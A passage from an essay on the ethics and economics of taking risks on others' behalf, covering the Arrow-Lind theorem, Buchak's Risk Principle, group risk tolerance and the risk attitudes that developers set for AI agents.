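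Thoma stipulates that the cases are independent, and a fleet of identical machines may not satisfy this condition. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, and its square is the variance. Suppose each case has variance s² and every pair of cases has correlation ρ. Adding up n cases gives n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

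Variance of the average = s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding cases shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. In the rescue case, the gamble saves on average 0.5 more people per case than the safe option, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Over 100 independent cases, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.15, so the risky policy's expected lead is about 3.3 standard deviations. If the correlation ρ is 0.1 instead, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.5 and the lead is only about 1 standard deviation. The chance that the risky policy does worse than the safe one rises from 0.04% to roughly 16%. Even with a million cases, the lead would be only about 1.05 standard deviations.

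The lane change is much more fragile because its average advantage, 0.001 deaths per case, is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 0.084. Over 100,000 independent cases, the expected total advantage is about 3.8 times its standard deviation. A correlation of just 0.0001 between cases cuts this to about 1.1. A spell of bad weather or a sensor that performs poorly at dusk could be enough to produce a correlation of that size.

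Copies of one system that estimate the odds of a rescue in the same way will all make the same mistake, whereas human coordinators make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Suppose every centre believes that the gamble has a 50% chance of success when the true figure is 30%. Over 100 cases, always gambling would then save only 90 people on average, and it would do worse than the safe policy about 78% of the time. With more cases, it would be even more likely to do worse.

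The designer will not know whether there is such an error. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of it, gambling still saves 138 people on average, but the chance of doing worse than the safe policy is about 16%. Her doubt creates a correlation of only about 0.03 between cases. A large number of cases can therefore give her false confidence. Before she relies on large numbers, she needs evidence about the errors that all the copies would share. Running more copies will provide that evidence only if she compares their predictions with what actually happened.

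Correlation alone doesn't justify the cautious policy, because the gamble still has the better average. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² would still prefer the gamble across 100 cases until ρ reached about a third. Shared errors can also affect the supposedly safe option. If every car underestimates how likely the person at the roadside is to fall, staying in lane will kill more than 300 people. But with correlation, the neutral policy is no longer almost certain to do better, so reasonable people can disagree about the policy as they did about the single case.

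### Dividing one gamble among many people

The colleague's lunch bet shows how pooling differs from dividing. He asked for 100 bets at full size, which added to his risk. Samuelson thought he should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2, which would have divided it. The table compares what one person faces under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average gain | Standard deviation | Worst result | Chance of a loss |
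|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full bet | $50 | $150 | −$100 | 50% |
| 100 full bets | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$10,000 | 0.04% |
| A hundredth share of one bet | $0.50 | $1.50 | −$1 | 50% |
| A hundredth share of each of 100 bets | $50 | $15 | −$100 | 0.04% |

Pooling alone makes a loss unlikely but makes the worst result 100 times larger, while dividing alone makes the stakes trivial but doesn't change the odds of losing. Insurance combines the two. In Samuelson's example, an insurance company that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the range of its possible losses. Each owner's position becomes safer only if the company doubles the number of its owners as well.

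The difference matters for an AI agent that makes separate decisions for separate users. Suppose an investment assistant takes the $200-or-$100 bet once for each of 100 savers. The savers almost certainly gain money as a group, but about half of them lose $100, and nobody receives the total. Unless the savers have agreed to share their results, each is in the first row of the table, and the group's near-certain gain doesn't justify the bet to a saver who would have refused it. If the assistant instead makes many small bets for one person, she does receive the total. Samuelson notes that any expected utility maximiser can be persuaded to take a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough compared with her wealth.

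Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the classic version of the argument from dividing risk among many people in 1970. The textbook chapter *The Arrow-Lind Theorem* states that the net benefits of a public project with uncertain returns must be independent of national income, and that the government must spread them over a sufficiently large population. Under these conditions, the total amount that people would pay to eliminate the risk tends to zero as the population grows, so the government can judge the project by its average return.

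For small risks, a person's risk premium is approximately ½Aσ², where σ is the standard deviation of what she stands to gain or lose and A is her absolute risk aversion, the measure that Pratt introduced. If n people share a project equally, each bears a standard deviation of σ/n:

Premium per person = ½A(σ/n)² = ½Aσ²/n²

Total premium = n × ½Aσ²/n² = ½Aσ²/n

The risk in each share falls with the square of n, while the number of shares rises only in proportion to n, so the total falls. Take A = 0.0001 per pound, which describes someone who would pay about £50 to avoid a coin toss for £1,000. If the project's return has a standard deviation of £10 million, the total premium is:

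- for 1,000 people, ½ × 0.0001 × (10,000,000)² ÷ 1,000 = £5 million, or £5,000 each;
- for a million people, £5,000, or half a penny each.

The theorem doesn't depend on this approximation. The textbook proves it by calculating how much a person's expected utility changes when she takes on the first tiny share of the project. If the project is independent of her other income, this change depends only on the average return. The random part of the return has no effect at this first step, because its good and bad surprises are as likely to come when she is rich as when she is poor.

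Sharing the risk this way allows a kind of risk neutrality that overrides nobody's attitude. If the million people were ten times as risk averse, the total premium would be £50,000, which is still negligible for a £10 million risk. Bold and cautious citizens would agree about the project because each would bear hardly any of the risk. Pooling doesn't guarantee this agreement, since Thoma's cautious driver disagrees with the neutral policy however many cars there are. When a group is too small for the risk to become negligible, members with different attitudes can do better than equal shares by giving more of the risk to those who mind it least.

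Even specialists sometimes mix up the two arguments. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, introduces the theorem with a passage from Arrow and Lind about the government's ability to pool a large number of projects. But Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's own explanation that the result comes from distributing each risk among many people, not from pooling investments. On their account, even a government with only one project could ignore its risk if the two conditions held.

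### Risks that come when everyone is poor

Economists have criticised the condition of independence from national income most. Baumstark and Gollier restrict the theorem to benefits that are independent of the economy's systematic risk, the risk that affects everyone at once. A new motorway carries more traffic in a boom, so its benefits are largest when people are already well off. Sharing this risk among more people doesn't help, because they all do badly at the same time.

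We can add this to the formula. If each person's other income has covariance c with the project's total return, the total premium is approximately:

Total premium = A·c + ½Aσ²/n

The first term doesn't contain n, so a larger population would not reduce it. Suppose each person's income has a standard deviation of £3,000 and a correlation of 0.2 with the £10 million project. Then c = 0.2 × 3,000 × 10,000,000, and the first term is £600,000. With a million people, the second term is £5,000. A government that ignored the risk would therefore miss a cost 120 times as large as the one the theorem justifies ignoring.

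The covariance can also be negative, and a risk-neutral government then undervalues the project. Gollier's examples are earthquake-resistant buildings, hospital capacity for pandemics and strategic oil reserves. Their benefits come when things are going badly for everyone, so they are worth more than their average return. An agent that is neutral about national risks would therefore build too few of them and too many motorways.

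In practice, governments make this adjustment through the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future benefits. According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires public projects to be evaluated at a rate that depends on their risk. The French rate is a riskless 1.2% plus a premium of 2% times the project's beta, which measures how strongly its benefits rise and fall with total consumption. A benefit of €1 million in ten years is worth about €888,000 today if the project's beta is zero and about €730,000 if it is one. Norway used a simpler version between 1997 and 2012, but an official report then recommended a single rate of 4%, partly because analysts had so much discretion in judging a project's risk that interested parties could influence the result. A less accurate rule may sometimes be better if it prevents this kind of manipulation.

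Gollier estimates that using one discount rate for every project causes large losses. In his model, the loss is equivalent to about 15% of global wealth if everyone uses the average cost of capital, and 45% if everyone uses the riskless rate and only 60% of the projects that pass at that rate go ahead. These figures assume that all investors make the error, including private ones, so they don't measure what governments alone lose. The model also relies on rare economic catastrophes to match market prices. The direction of the error is much less controversial than its size. In a survey that Gollier cites, more than 75% of professional economists supported adjusting the rate for each project's risk.

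Large AI deployments can violate the same condition. If one assistant manages the savings of a million people and buys them all similar shares, they will all lose money at the same time, probably during a recession that also threatens their jobs. Splitting the losses equally would leave each saver with about the same loss as before.

### Harms that do not shrink when people share them

The theorem also requires each person's share to become negligible as the population grows. Foldes and Rees's *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977) listed three cases where this doesn't happen. A public good, such as clean air, isn't divided among people, since one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Some projects, such as an electricity grid, have to grow with the population. And some benefits and costs fall on a small group, such as people living beside a new airport, however large the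 country is.

Arrow and Lind avoided the last problem by assuming that the government takes all the gains, compensates all the losses and divides the net result among taxpayers. They acknowledged that this was unrealistic. Foldes and Rees showed that a realistic tax system creates difficulties even for ordinary projects. For example, irrigation raises farmers' incomes, the government taxes those incomes, and the revenue changes everyone's tax rate or the public services they receive. Each person's gain from this depends on her income, so her share of the project is no longer independent of what she earns. Foldes and Rees concluded that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances.

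Pollution is a clear example of a harm that doesn't get smaller for each person as more people are exposed to it. Anthony Fisher discussed such environmental externalities in a 1973 article on the Arrow-Lind theorem. Suppose a factory's emissions expose each person nearby to an uncertain harm with a standard deviation of £100. With A = 0.0001, each would pay ½ × 0.0001 × 100² = £0.50 to avoid the uncertainty. A million people would pay £500,000 in total, and ten million would pay £5 million. The total cost of the risk therefore grows with the population, whereas in Arrow and Lind's case it shrinks toward zero.

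A death can't be divided among many people as a financial loss can. When a million taxpayers share a loss of £10 million, each loses £10. When a million people share a risk that will kill one of them, each faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, but the person who dies loses as much as if she had faced the danger alone. Spreading the risk changes who might die and how worried each person needs to be beforehand. Whether it is fairer to spread such risks or to concentrate them is a separate question, but spreading them doesn't turn a death into a million small losses. For the rescue centre and the self-driving car, the case for risk neutrality therefore has to rely on pooling and on how independent the cases are, since the loss can't be divided.

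## The case for caution, and for leaving the choice to the chooser

Someone who must choose once, for a person she hardly knows, can't follow that person's risk attitude or count on good and bad luck cancelling out over many cases. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes the Risk Principle for such choices. Under this principle, she should choose as the person would choose for himself if she knows which risks he is willing to take, and otherwise as though he had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.

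In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has moderate pain from a shoulder injury that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would reduce the pain of a pulled muscle to mild. People could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him, whatever you would do in his place. If you chose heat, he could criticise you even if he turned out to have a spasm. Heat would be the right choice only if a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

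Buchak thinks that tastes differ from risk attitudes in this respect. If you are buying the same acquaintance an ice cream, you might choose the flavour most people like. But learning that most people would risk the heat shouldn't sway you if a sizeable minority would not. The principle therefore differs from acting on your best guess about the person's risk attitude, which would usually be closer to the average.

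The case for caution depends on how cautious a reasonable person can be. Buchak's example of unreasonable caution is someone who misses many good things by always staying at home for fear of a car accident. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes a more exact suggestion from Buchak's later work on climate change, that a reasonable person may care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. A ratio of five to one means that r(0.5) = 1/6, and one risk function that fits is r(p) = p^2.58.

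For Thoma's patient, this function makes the 10% chance of losing 18 years as bad as losing about 4.3 years for certain. A doctor who didn't know the patient's attitude would have to choose a certain loss of 4 years over the gamble. Buchak's default is therefore much more demanding than a general preference for safety.

### Whose complaints count

Buchak argues that a chooser should do what nobody could reasonably fault. The chooser may take an option if, and only if, no reasonable person could reject it as too risky. Thoma objects in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that Buchak doesn't explain why complaints about excessive risk count but complaints about excessive caution don't. A bold patient could complain that she lost 4 years because her doctor avoided a danger she would gladly have faced. If such complaints also counted, a reasonable person could reject either treatment, and the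 doctor would have no permissible choice.

Buchak's explanation, later in her article, is that the chooser owes the person a justification whenever another choice would have turned out better, and a stronger one when he has ended up badly off. If heat has left the acquaintance in intense pain, it sounds irresponsible to tell him that he might have had a spasm, which heat would have relieved. If ice has left him in moderate pain, the chooser has a good answer, which is that heat might have caused intense pain. Buchak adds that the chooser owes some justification even to people who end up fairly well off, so the default isn't to consider only the worst case.

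This supports some caution, but it gives weaker support for adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude. The claim that bad outcomes need a stronger justification is nearly the same as the caution it is supposed to justify. Buchak replies that nobody could reasonably demand more justification for bad outcomes than her default provides. That protects the chooser from complaints about recklessness, but it doesn't answer the bold patient, who would accept more risk.

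Buchak has also defended caution as a way to be fair to a person's possible future selves, with special concern for the one who ends up worst off. Thoma points out that this reason would apply equally when the chooser knows the person's risk attitude, yet in that case Buchak says the chooser should defer to that attitude. In her 2026 conference talk, Buchak proposed a single schema for choosing for others, whether or not their attitudes are known.

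### From risks to shares

Buchak also uses the Risk Principle to argue about how a society should distribute benefits. Like John Harsanyi and John Rawls before her, she asks what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which member of society they will be. Choosing a policy is then like choosing a gamble in which each person's life is a possible outcome. Buchak's argument has five premises:

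1. People behind the veil agree on how good each life would be for the person living it.
2. They give themselves an equal chance of being each person.
3. They maximise risk-weighted expected utility.
4. We should ascribe to them the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude.
5. Their preferences determine how we ought to distribute benefits.

It follows that we should rank policies by the risk-weighted formula, with shares of the population in place of probabilities. Buchak compares a policy that gives everyone a welfare of 4 with one that gives 20% of people 1, 50% of people 4, 29% of people 6 and 1% of people 7. The unequal policy has a slightly higher average, 4.01, so Harsanyi's utilitarian ranking favours it. With r(p) = p², which Buchak uses as an illustration, its value is:

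1 + (0.8)² × 3 + (0.3)² × 2 + (0.01)² × 1 ≈ 3.10

The equal policy is now clearly better. Rawls's rule also favours it, but for a different reason, since that rule counts only the worst-off group. Buchak's ranking gives extra weight to worse-off people but still counts everyone. For example, it would not necessarily favour taking 2,000 units of welfare from better-off people to give worse-off people 10.

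Once people know who they are, they can take bolder risks with their own lives. Buchak doesn't allow policymakers the same freedom, because a policy can benefit one person at another's expense, whereas a gambler's possible gains and losses are all her own. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects an earlier step in the argument, the equal-chance assumption, as untenable.

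Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, considers policies whose results are uncertain, a case Buchak leaves aside. In his example, a policy affects two people, Cat and Dan, and its results depend on which of two equally likely states occurs. Nebel values a distribution at three quarters of the worse-off person's welfare plus a quarter of the better-off person's. Cat and Dan apply the same weights to their own worse and better outcomes.

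| Policy | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Value of the distribution in each state | Value of the prospect to Cat and to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

A policymaker could value the distribution in each state and then apply the risk weights to those values. She would then choose C, which is worth 32 for certain, over D, which is worth ¾ × 29 + ¼ × 39 = 31.5. But Cat and Dan both prefer D, as they would on any plausible theory of rational choice, because D gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching any level of welfare and a better chance of reaching some.

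She could instead value each person's prospect and then give extra weight to the person with the worse one. She would then choose E, at 32, over D, at ¾ × 29 + ¼ × 39 = 31.5. This method respects Cat and Dan's unanimous preferences, but it selects E even though D produces a better distribution in both states.

Nebel argues that Buchak's veil requires neither method. A person behind it doesn't know whether she is Cat or Dan, or which state obtains, so she faces four equally likely possibilities and should apply her risk weights to all four together. She would correctly rank D first but would rank F above both C and E, even though C produces a better distribution than F in both states, and Cat and Dan both prefer E to F.

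The problem arises even though Cat and Dan have the same risk attitude in these examples, and Nebel proves a more general version that doesn't depend on the particular weights. The results of real policies are almost always uncertain, so his result is a serious objection to using the Risk Principle to rank policies for a whole society, but it doesn't show that you should put heat on a stranger's shoulder.

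### Future people and climate policy

Nobody can ask people who will be born in a century how much risk they would accept. According to Mogensen, Buchak infers that when a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should make a very risk-avoidant choice. On this view, climate policy should give far more weight to the worst outcomes than a calculation of average results would, much as supporters of the precautionary principle recommend.

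Suppose a policy gives future people an even chance of losing 2% or 20% of their income, and each percentage point is equally bad. The average loss is 11%. If r(0.5) = 1/6, the better outcome gets a weight of 1/6 instead of 1/2, and the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 20 − 18/6 = 17%. Buchak's default would therefore justify spending far more on prevention than the average loss would.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew draws a more disturbing conclusion from similar premises. Humanity's survival is also a gamble that could go terribly wrong. Under plausible assumptions about the odds, a very risk-avoidant person who wanted to maximise total welfare would prefer humanity to die out early. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to distrust that way of setting priorities. Mogensen instead questions whether respect for future people's risk attitudes supports such caution. The Risk Principle covers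 choices for one individual, and he argues that no known way of extending it to groups both respects people's risk attitudes and gives acceptable results when our choices affect who will exist.

### When the safe option isn't good enough

Caution is harder to defend when the cautious option is certain to leave someone badly off. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that a chooser may sometimes take a risky option for another person even if another option has higher expected utility. The chooser needs a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turns out, and Hecht thinks one is easier to give when all the options are bad. According to Thoma, Hecht's argument requires the gamble to offer a chance of lifting the person above the threshold of a minimally decent life.

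For example, suppose a decent life requires a welfare of 50. The safe option gives 40 for certain, and the gamble has a 30% chance of 60 and a 70% chance of 30. The gamble averages 39, so neither a neutral nor a cautious chooser would take it. But if a chooser does take it and it fails, they can say that the safe option would certainly have left the person without a decent life. Buchak's default would rule out the gamble for anyone whose attitude is unknown, which seems too strict.

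Hecht's example is a counterexample to both caution and neutrality only if the gamble still has the lower average after counting everything of value, including reaching the threshold. If reaching it is worth an extra 10 units, the gamble averages 42 and a risk-neutral chooser would take it too.

Jonker (2020) argues in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* that vulnerability is a reason for caution. He discusses companies and aid agencies that make decisions for people in poor countries, such as whether a factory should have one emergency exit or two. The people with the most control over such decisions have the least to lose from them. Temporary setbacks can also trap people in poverty for a long time, leaving them fewer choices later.

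Jonker would prefer that the people exposed to a risk take part in the decision. He doesn't think asking them is always enough, because a worker who needs a job and knows the company could easily move its factory elsewhere may claim to accept more danger than she really would. Where participation is impossible or unreliable, he proposes a Vulnerability Veto, under which a chooser facing two options with the same expected effect on well-being must take the one whose worst outcome is less bad.

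Hecht and Jonker disagree less than they first appear to. Jonker's veto applies only when other things are equal, and he allows a worse floor for a greater expected benefit or some other reason. A person's only chance of a decent life could be such a reason. His argument is strongest for people just above poverty who could fall into it, while Hecht's is strongest for people who will remain below a decent standard unless a gamble succeeds. The hard cases are people already below that standard who could still fall much further, such as a family that might lose its only land.

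### Disasters on the chooser's watch

Buchak, Hecht and Jonker all look for a justification in the situation of the person who bears the risk, while Luc Bovens looks at the chooser. In a 2015 article that Thoma discusses, he argues that it is perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if their own choices would be fully rational and informed. The chooser feels responsible for the result and may refuse to risk a disaster "on my watch". On this view, a doctor may give Thoma's patient the sure loss of 2 years even if the doctor knows that the patient would rather gamble.

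The doctor's dread of a disaster is a real burden, but it falls on her, so if she counts it among the outcomes, she is no longer choosing purely on the patient's behalf. Thoma therefore reads Bovens as arguing instead that the chooser's sense of responsibility indicates that the risk attitude is hers to decide, which is a version of the permissive answer. Thoma also notes that permissiveness is initially somewhat plausible if nothing requires deference, since people may then be as free to use different risk attitudes for others as they are for themselves.

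But Thoma asks why, if the chooser may decide the risk attitude, she may only be more cautious than the patient and not bolder. Drawing on Hecht's argument, Thoma suggests that a bold chooser could say she can't accept being responsible for depriving a vulnerable person of the chance of a decent life.

Bovens might reply that people are more responsible for harm they cause than for benefits they fail to provide. That would support caution where the safe option is to leave someone as she is. But the reply doesn't help with Thoma's patient, because both treatments can shorten her life. A doctor who chooses the sure loss takes 2 years from her, when the other treatment had a 90% chance of taking none. Responsibility for harm therefore gives the doctor reasons on both sides, so Bovens's argument, if it works at all, seems to permit boldness as well as caution.

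### When a developer sets the default

A company that sets an AI agent's default risk attitude can also say that any disasters will happen while it is responsible for the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that because developers design and supervise their agents, they share responsibility for what the agents do. One of their examples is a 2016 collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus. They say that the passenger was neither asked nor able to supervise the car, and that Google accepted some of the responsibility. In another example, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy.

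Developers owe a duty of care to users as well as obligations to outsiders. Clatterbuck and colleagues define this duty as a requirement to take precautions against foreseeable harms. They treat whether agents should be risk averse by default as part of developers' moral duties to users. Developers also have their own reasons to avoid recklessness, which can expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputation.

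These reasons can make a developer more cautious than its users would want. Users may sue if they lose their savings but may never notice if their savings grow too slowly. At the past returns of the two Charles Schwab portfolios described earlier, $10,000 would grow in 30 years to about $103,000 in the conservative one and $174,000 in the aggressive one. A developer that chose the conservative portfolio mainly to protect itself would be like the doctor who counts her own dread among the outcomes.

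Clatterbuck and colleagues recognise that a strategy can protect a developer legally and still be morally risky. They think that Air Canada could probably have avoided the refund with a disclaimer, but that such disclaimers make users trust a product less. On their account, an agent's competence also depends partly on its user's risk attitude. A very cautious agent could therefore be untrustworthy from a bold user's point of view, however rarely it caused a disaster.

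Under Buchak's Risk Principle, a cautious default lasts only until the agent learns its user's attitude, which an AI agent can often do by asking. Under Bovens's view, the developer could keep the agent cautious even after the user had asked it to take more risks. If Thoma is right that the same reasoning permits boldness, a developer eager for impressive results could also give every user an agent that takes more risks than most of them would accept. A developer who acts on its own risk attitude may decide how much risk millions of people take, many more than any doctor treats.

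## The case for one collective risk attitude

A designer who must set one policy for many people could adopt the risk attitude of the group itself. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, notes that if every manager in a firm applies her own attitude, one unit may turn down an investment that another would accept. Some advisers therefore recommend that a firm declare a single attitude, perhaps in its charter, which employees and shareholders accept by joining. A developer could publish an AI agent's risk setting in the same way, but would still have to decide which attitude to publish. Unlike employees and shareholders, people affected by a public policy usually can't decline to join.

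### The attitude that risk sharing produces

The most precise account of a group's risk attitude applies to people who can share gains and losses. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), the economist Robert Wilson analysed groups that make one decision under uncertainty and divide the result. The mathematics is simplest if each member has an exponential utility function:

u(x) = −e^(−x/T)

T is the person's risk tolerance, the inverse of absolute risk aversion. Someone with a tolerance of £10,000 is roughly indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of winning £10,000 or losing £5,000. Her certainty equivalent for any gamble with payoff x is −T times the natural logarithm of the average of e^(−x/T).

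Suppose Ann's risk tolerance is £10,000 and Ben's is £30,000. They can take a gamble with an even chance of winning £20,000 or losing £12,000, which gains £4,000 on average.

| Arrangement | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes it alone | −£5,470 | £0 | −£5,470 |
| Ben takes it alone | £0 | −£80 | −£80 |
| They share it equally | −£910 | £950 | £40 |
| Ann takes a quarter, Ben three quarters | £220 | £660 | £880 |

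Neither Ann nor Ben would accept the gamble alone, but both gain if they divide it in proportion to their risk tolerances, with Ann taking a quarter and Ben three quarters. No other division is worth more to them in total. If the ratio of Ann's marginal utility to Ben's differed between winning and losing, both could gain from a trade that gave one of them more after a win and the other more after a loss. With exponential utilities, the ratio stays constant only if they share any change in the total in these proportions. They may also agree on a fixed side payment.

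Ann's share of a total x is then x/4. Dividing this by her tolerance of £10,000 gives x/40,000. Ben's share is 3x/4, and dividing it by his tolerance of £30,000 also gives x/40,000. Since the same quantity determines both utilities, Ann and Ben rank all gambles in the same way, as would one person with a tolerance of £40,000. The group's risk tolerance is therefore the sum of its members' tolerances. Ann is still three times as risk averse as Ben, but they no longer disagree about what to do, so using the collective attitude overrides neither of them. The earlier argument from dividing risk among many people also relies on adding tolerances. A million people like Ann, for example, have a combined tolerance of £10 billion.

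Pratt and Zeckhauser consider groups that need unanimous consent to change the status quo. Ann and Ben would both consent to the proportional division. Under equal shares, Ann would veto the gamble unless Ben paid her at least £910, nearly all of his gain.

Smith studies the common case where shares are already fixed. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a firm and has tolerance T would like the firm to act with tolerance T/s. With equal shares, Ann would like the pair to have a tolerance of £20,000, and Ben would like £60,000. Smith proves that if the group respects unanimous preferences, and its own preferences are complete and change smoothly, its tolerance must lie between these figures. Narrowing the range requires further assumptions. Depending on which tolerance in the range the pair adopts, they could value the gamble at anything from about −£1,820 to £1,890. Smith also concludes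 that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should tolerate much more risk than decision analysts usually recommend.

With other utility functions, the group's attitude can change as it gets richer or poorer. Suppose two members differ in relative risk aversion, which measures caution about gambles on a given fraction of one's wealth. One has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 2. If they would divide £20,000 equally, then an efficient rule gives the bolder member £1 million out of £1.1 million, but only £100 out of £1,100. The group's relative risk aversion is about 1.05 when it has the larger sum and 1.83 when it has the smaller one, so no single value would represent it in all circumstances. The bolder member gets most of the money when the group is rich because she agreed to take most of the losses when it is poor.

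Members may also disagree about the odds. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, showed for a special case that a group acts like an individual whose risk preferences and probabilities combine those of its members. In his main result, Wilson treated linear sharing rules, like the one Ann and Ben use, as necessary for a group to act this way when beliefs differ. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected this result by showing that such rules are sufficient but not always necessary.

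All of this depends on the members sharing the results. Suppose the whole gamble falls on Ann. To achieve the efficient division, she must give Ben £15,000 if it succeeds, and he must give her £9,000 if it fails. Without an agreement to make these payments, an agent that used their combined tolerance of £40,000 would value the gamble at £880, even though Ann would pay about £5,470 to avoid it and Ben would get nothing. Users of the same AI assistant rarely have such agreements, and some losses can't be transferred, such as the years of life that Thoma's patient may lose.

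### The average attitude

When people can't share the losses, a policymaker could still use the average risk attitude in the population. Tobey Scharding defends this in *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020). Contractualists hold that a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Scharding objects to two contractualist approaches to risk because people's risk preferences vary, so some people could reasonably reject the thresholds these approaches set. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, she also thinks honouring every individual's attitude would be unworkable. She instead proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks that fall below it.

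Using the average risk attitude gives everyone some influence, and a regulator can apply it to risks that nobody can avoid individually, such as those from a new kind of vehicle. But Scharding's objection to the other approaches seems to apply to her own. Someone more cautious than average may have to live with risks they would reject, and it isn't obvious why learning the population's average should make their rejection unreasonable. A defender could reply that the cautious person would be asking everyone else to live by their attitude. That is a good reason to deny them a veto, but it doesn't show that the average is the right compromise.

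The rule also treats bold and cautious people differently, because it lets a policymaker choose less risk than the average person would accept, but never more. Bold people could complain about the benefits they lose, as they could under Buchak's cautious default.

A further difficulty is that different ways of averaging risk attitudes can give opposite answers. Suppose a policy would give Ann and Ben each an even chance of winning £20,000 or losing £9,000. Their average risk tolerance is £20,000, and someone with that tolerance would value the gamble at about £650. Averaging their risk aversions, which are the inverses of their tolerances, gives the equivalent of a £15,000 tolerance, and someone with that tolerance would value the gamble at about −£630. A third method, averaging the values that Ann and Ben each place on the gamble, gives −£240.

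Extreme attitudes make the choice of scale even more important. A risk-neutral person has infinite risk tolerance, so if she joined Ann and Ben, the average tolerance would be infinite and the group would have to be risk neutral too. If we averaged risk aversions instead, hers would be zero and the group would remain cautious. Any average also gives people an incentive to exaggerate. Someone who wants slightly more risk than the current average could shift the average further by claiming to be much bolder than she is.

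### The median and the majority

The median attitude avoids some of these problems. Half the population is at least as cautious as the median person and half is at least as bold, whichever scale we use to measure risk attitudes. Someone bolder than the median can't shift it by claiming to be bolder still. If people with exponential utilities vote between a gamble and a sure amount, the majority agrees with the median voter, because anyone bolder than a person who accepts the gamble will accept it too.

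The median and majority choices can differ when every option is risky. Suppose the three voters are Ann, whose risk tolerance is now only £3,000; Ben, whose tolerance is still £30,000; and Cleo, who is risk neutral. The table gives each voter's certainty equivalent for three gambles.

| Gamble | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 10% chance of £100,000, otherwise nothing | £320 | £3,040 | £10,000 |
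| Y: 80% chance of winning £10,000, 20% chance of losing £5,000 | −£250 | £6,340 | £7,000 |
| Z: even chance of winning £40,000 or losing £10,000 | −£7,920 | £5,600 | £15,000 |

Ben has the median attitude and would choose Y. But Ann and Cleo both prefer X to Y, Ann because X can't lose money and Cleo because it has a higher average. Ben and Cleo prefer Z to X, and Ann and Ben prefer Y to Z, so whatever the group chooses, a majority would prefer something else. If an agent asked its users to vote on two options at a time, the result could depend on the order of the votes.

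A vote also doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. In a choice between X and Z, the majority would impose on Ann a gamble worth £8,240 less to her than the alternative. The median therefore works best when the options form a simple scale from safe to risky and no one has much more to lose than the others.

### A society as cautious as its members

Whatever a society's risk attitude is, it seems society should become more risk averse if all its members do. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, combines this requirement with respect for unanimous preferences (ex ante Pareto) and assumes that individuals and society both maximise expected utility. Together these conditions lead to a kind of dictatorship.

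On the standard definition, one person is more risk averse than another if they rank sure outcomes the same way and the second accepts every gamble that the first would accept in place of a sure outcome. For any two populations whose members rank sure outcomes identically but have different risk attitudes, Hayashi imagines a third that is more cautious than both. By his requirement, society's ranking for the third population must be more risk averse than its ranking for either of the others, so all three rankings must agree about sure outcomes. Society's ranking of sure distributions therefore can't depend on its members' risk attitudes.

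But a theorem of Harsanyi's implies that under ex ante Pareto, society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This sum depends on risk attitudes, because making someone more risk averse changes the curvature of her utility function and therefore how society compares her gains with other people's. The two requirements are compatible only if one person has all the weight. If money is the only good and everyone prefers more of it for themselves, one person's risk attitude must determine every social choice.

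In a version of Hayashi's example, two people start out risk neutral, and society adds up their utilities, which at first equal their winnings. Society can give one person £100 and the other nothing, or take a gamble in which both get £30 or both get £45, with equal chances. It chooses the certain option, because £100 is more than either possible total of the gamble, £60 or £90. Then both people become risk averse, with square-root utilities. The certain option now has a total utility of √100 = 10 and the gamble has at least 2 × √30 ≈ 11, so society switches to the gamble even though both people have become more cautious.

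Few people would call the society reckless for this, because the new utilities make it care more about equality and the certain option is very unequal. Hayashi makes a related point in his conclusion: applying expected utility theory to a society ties its attitude to risk to its attitude to inequality. A natural response is to apply his requirement only when a change in risk attitudes doesn't also change which distributions are best. The problem doesn't arise for two identical people who always receive equal amounts.

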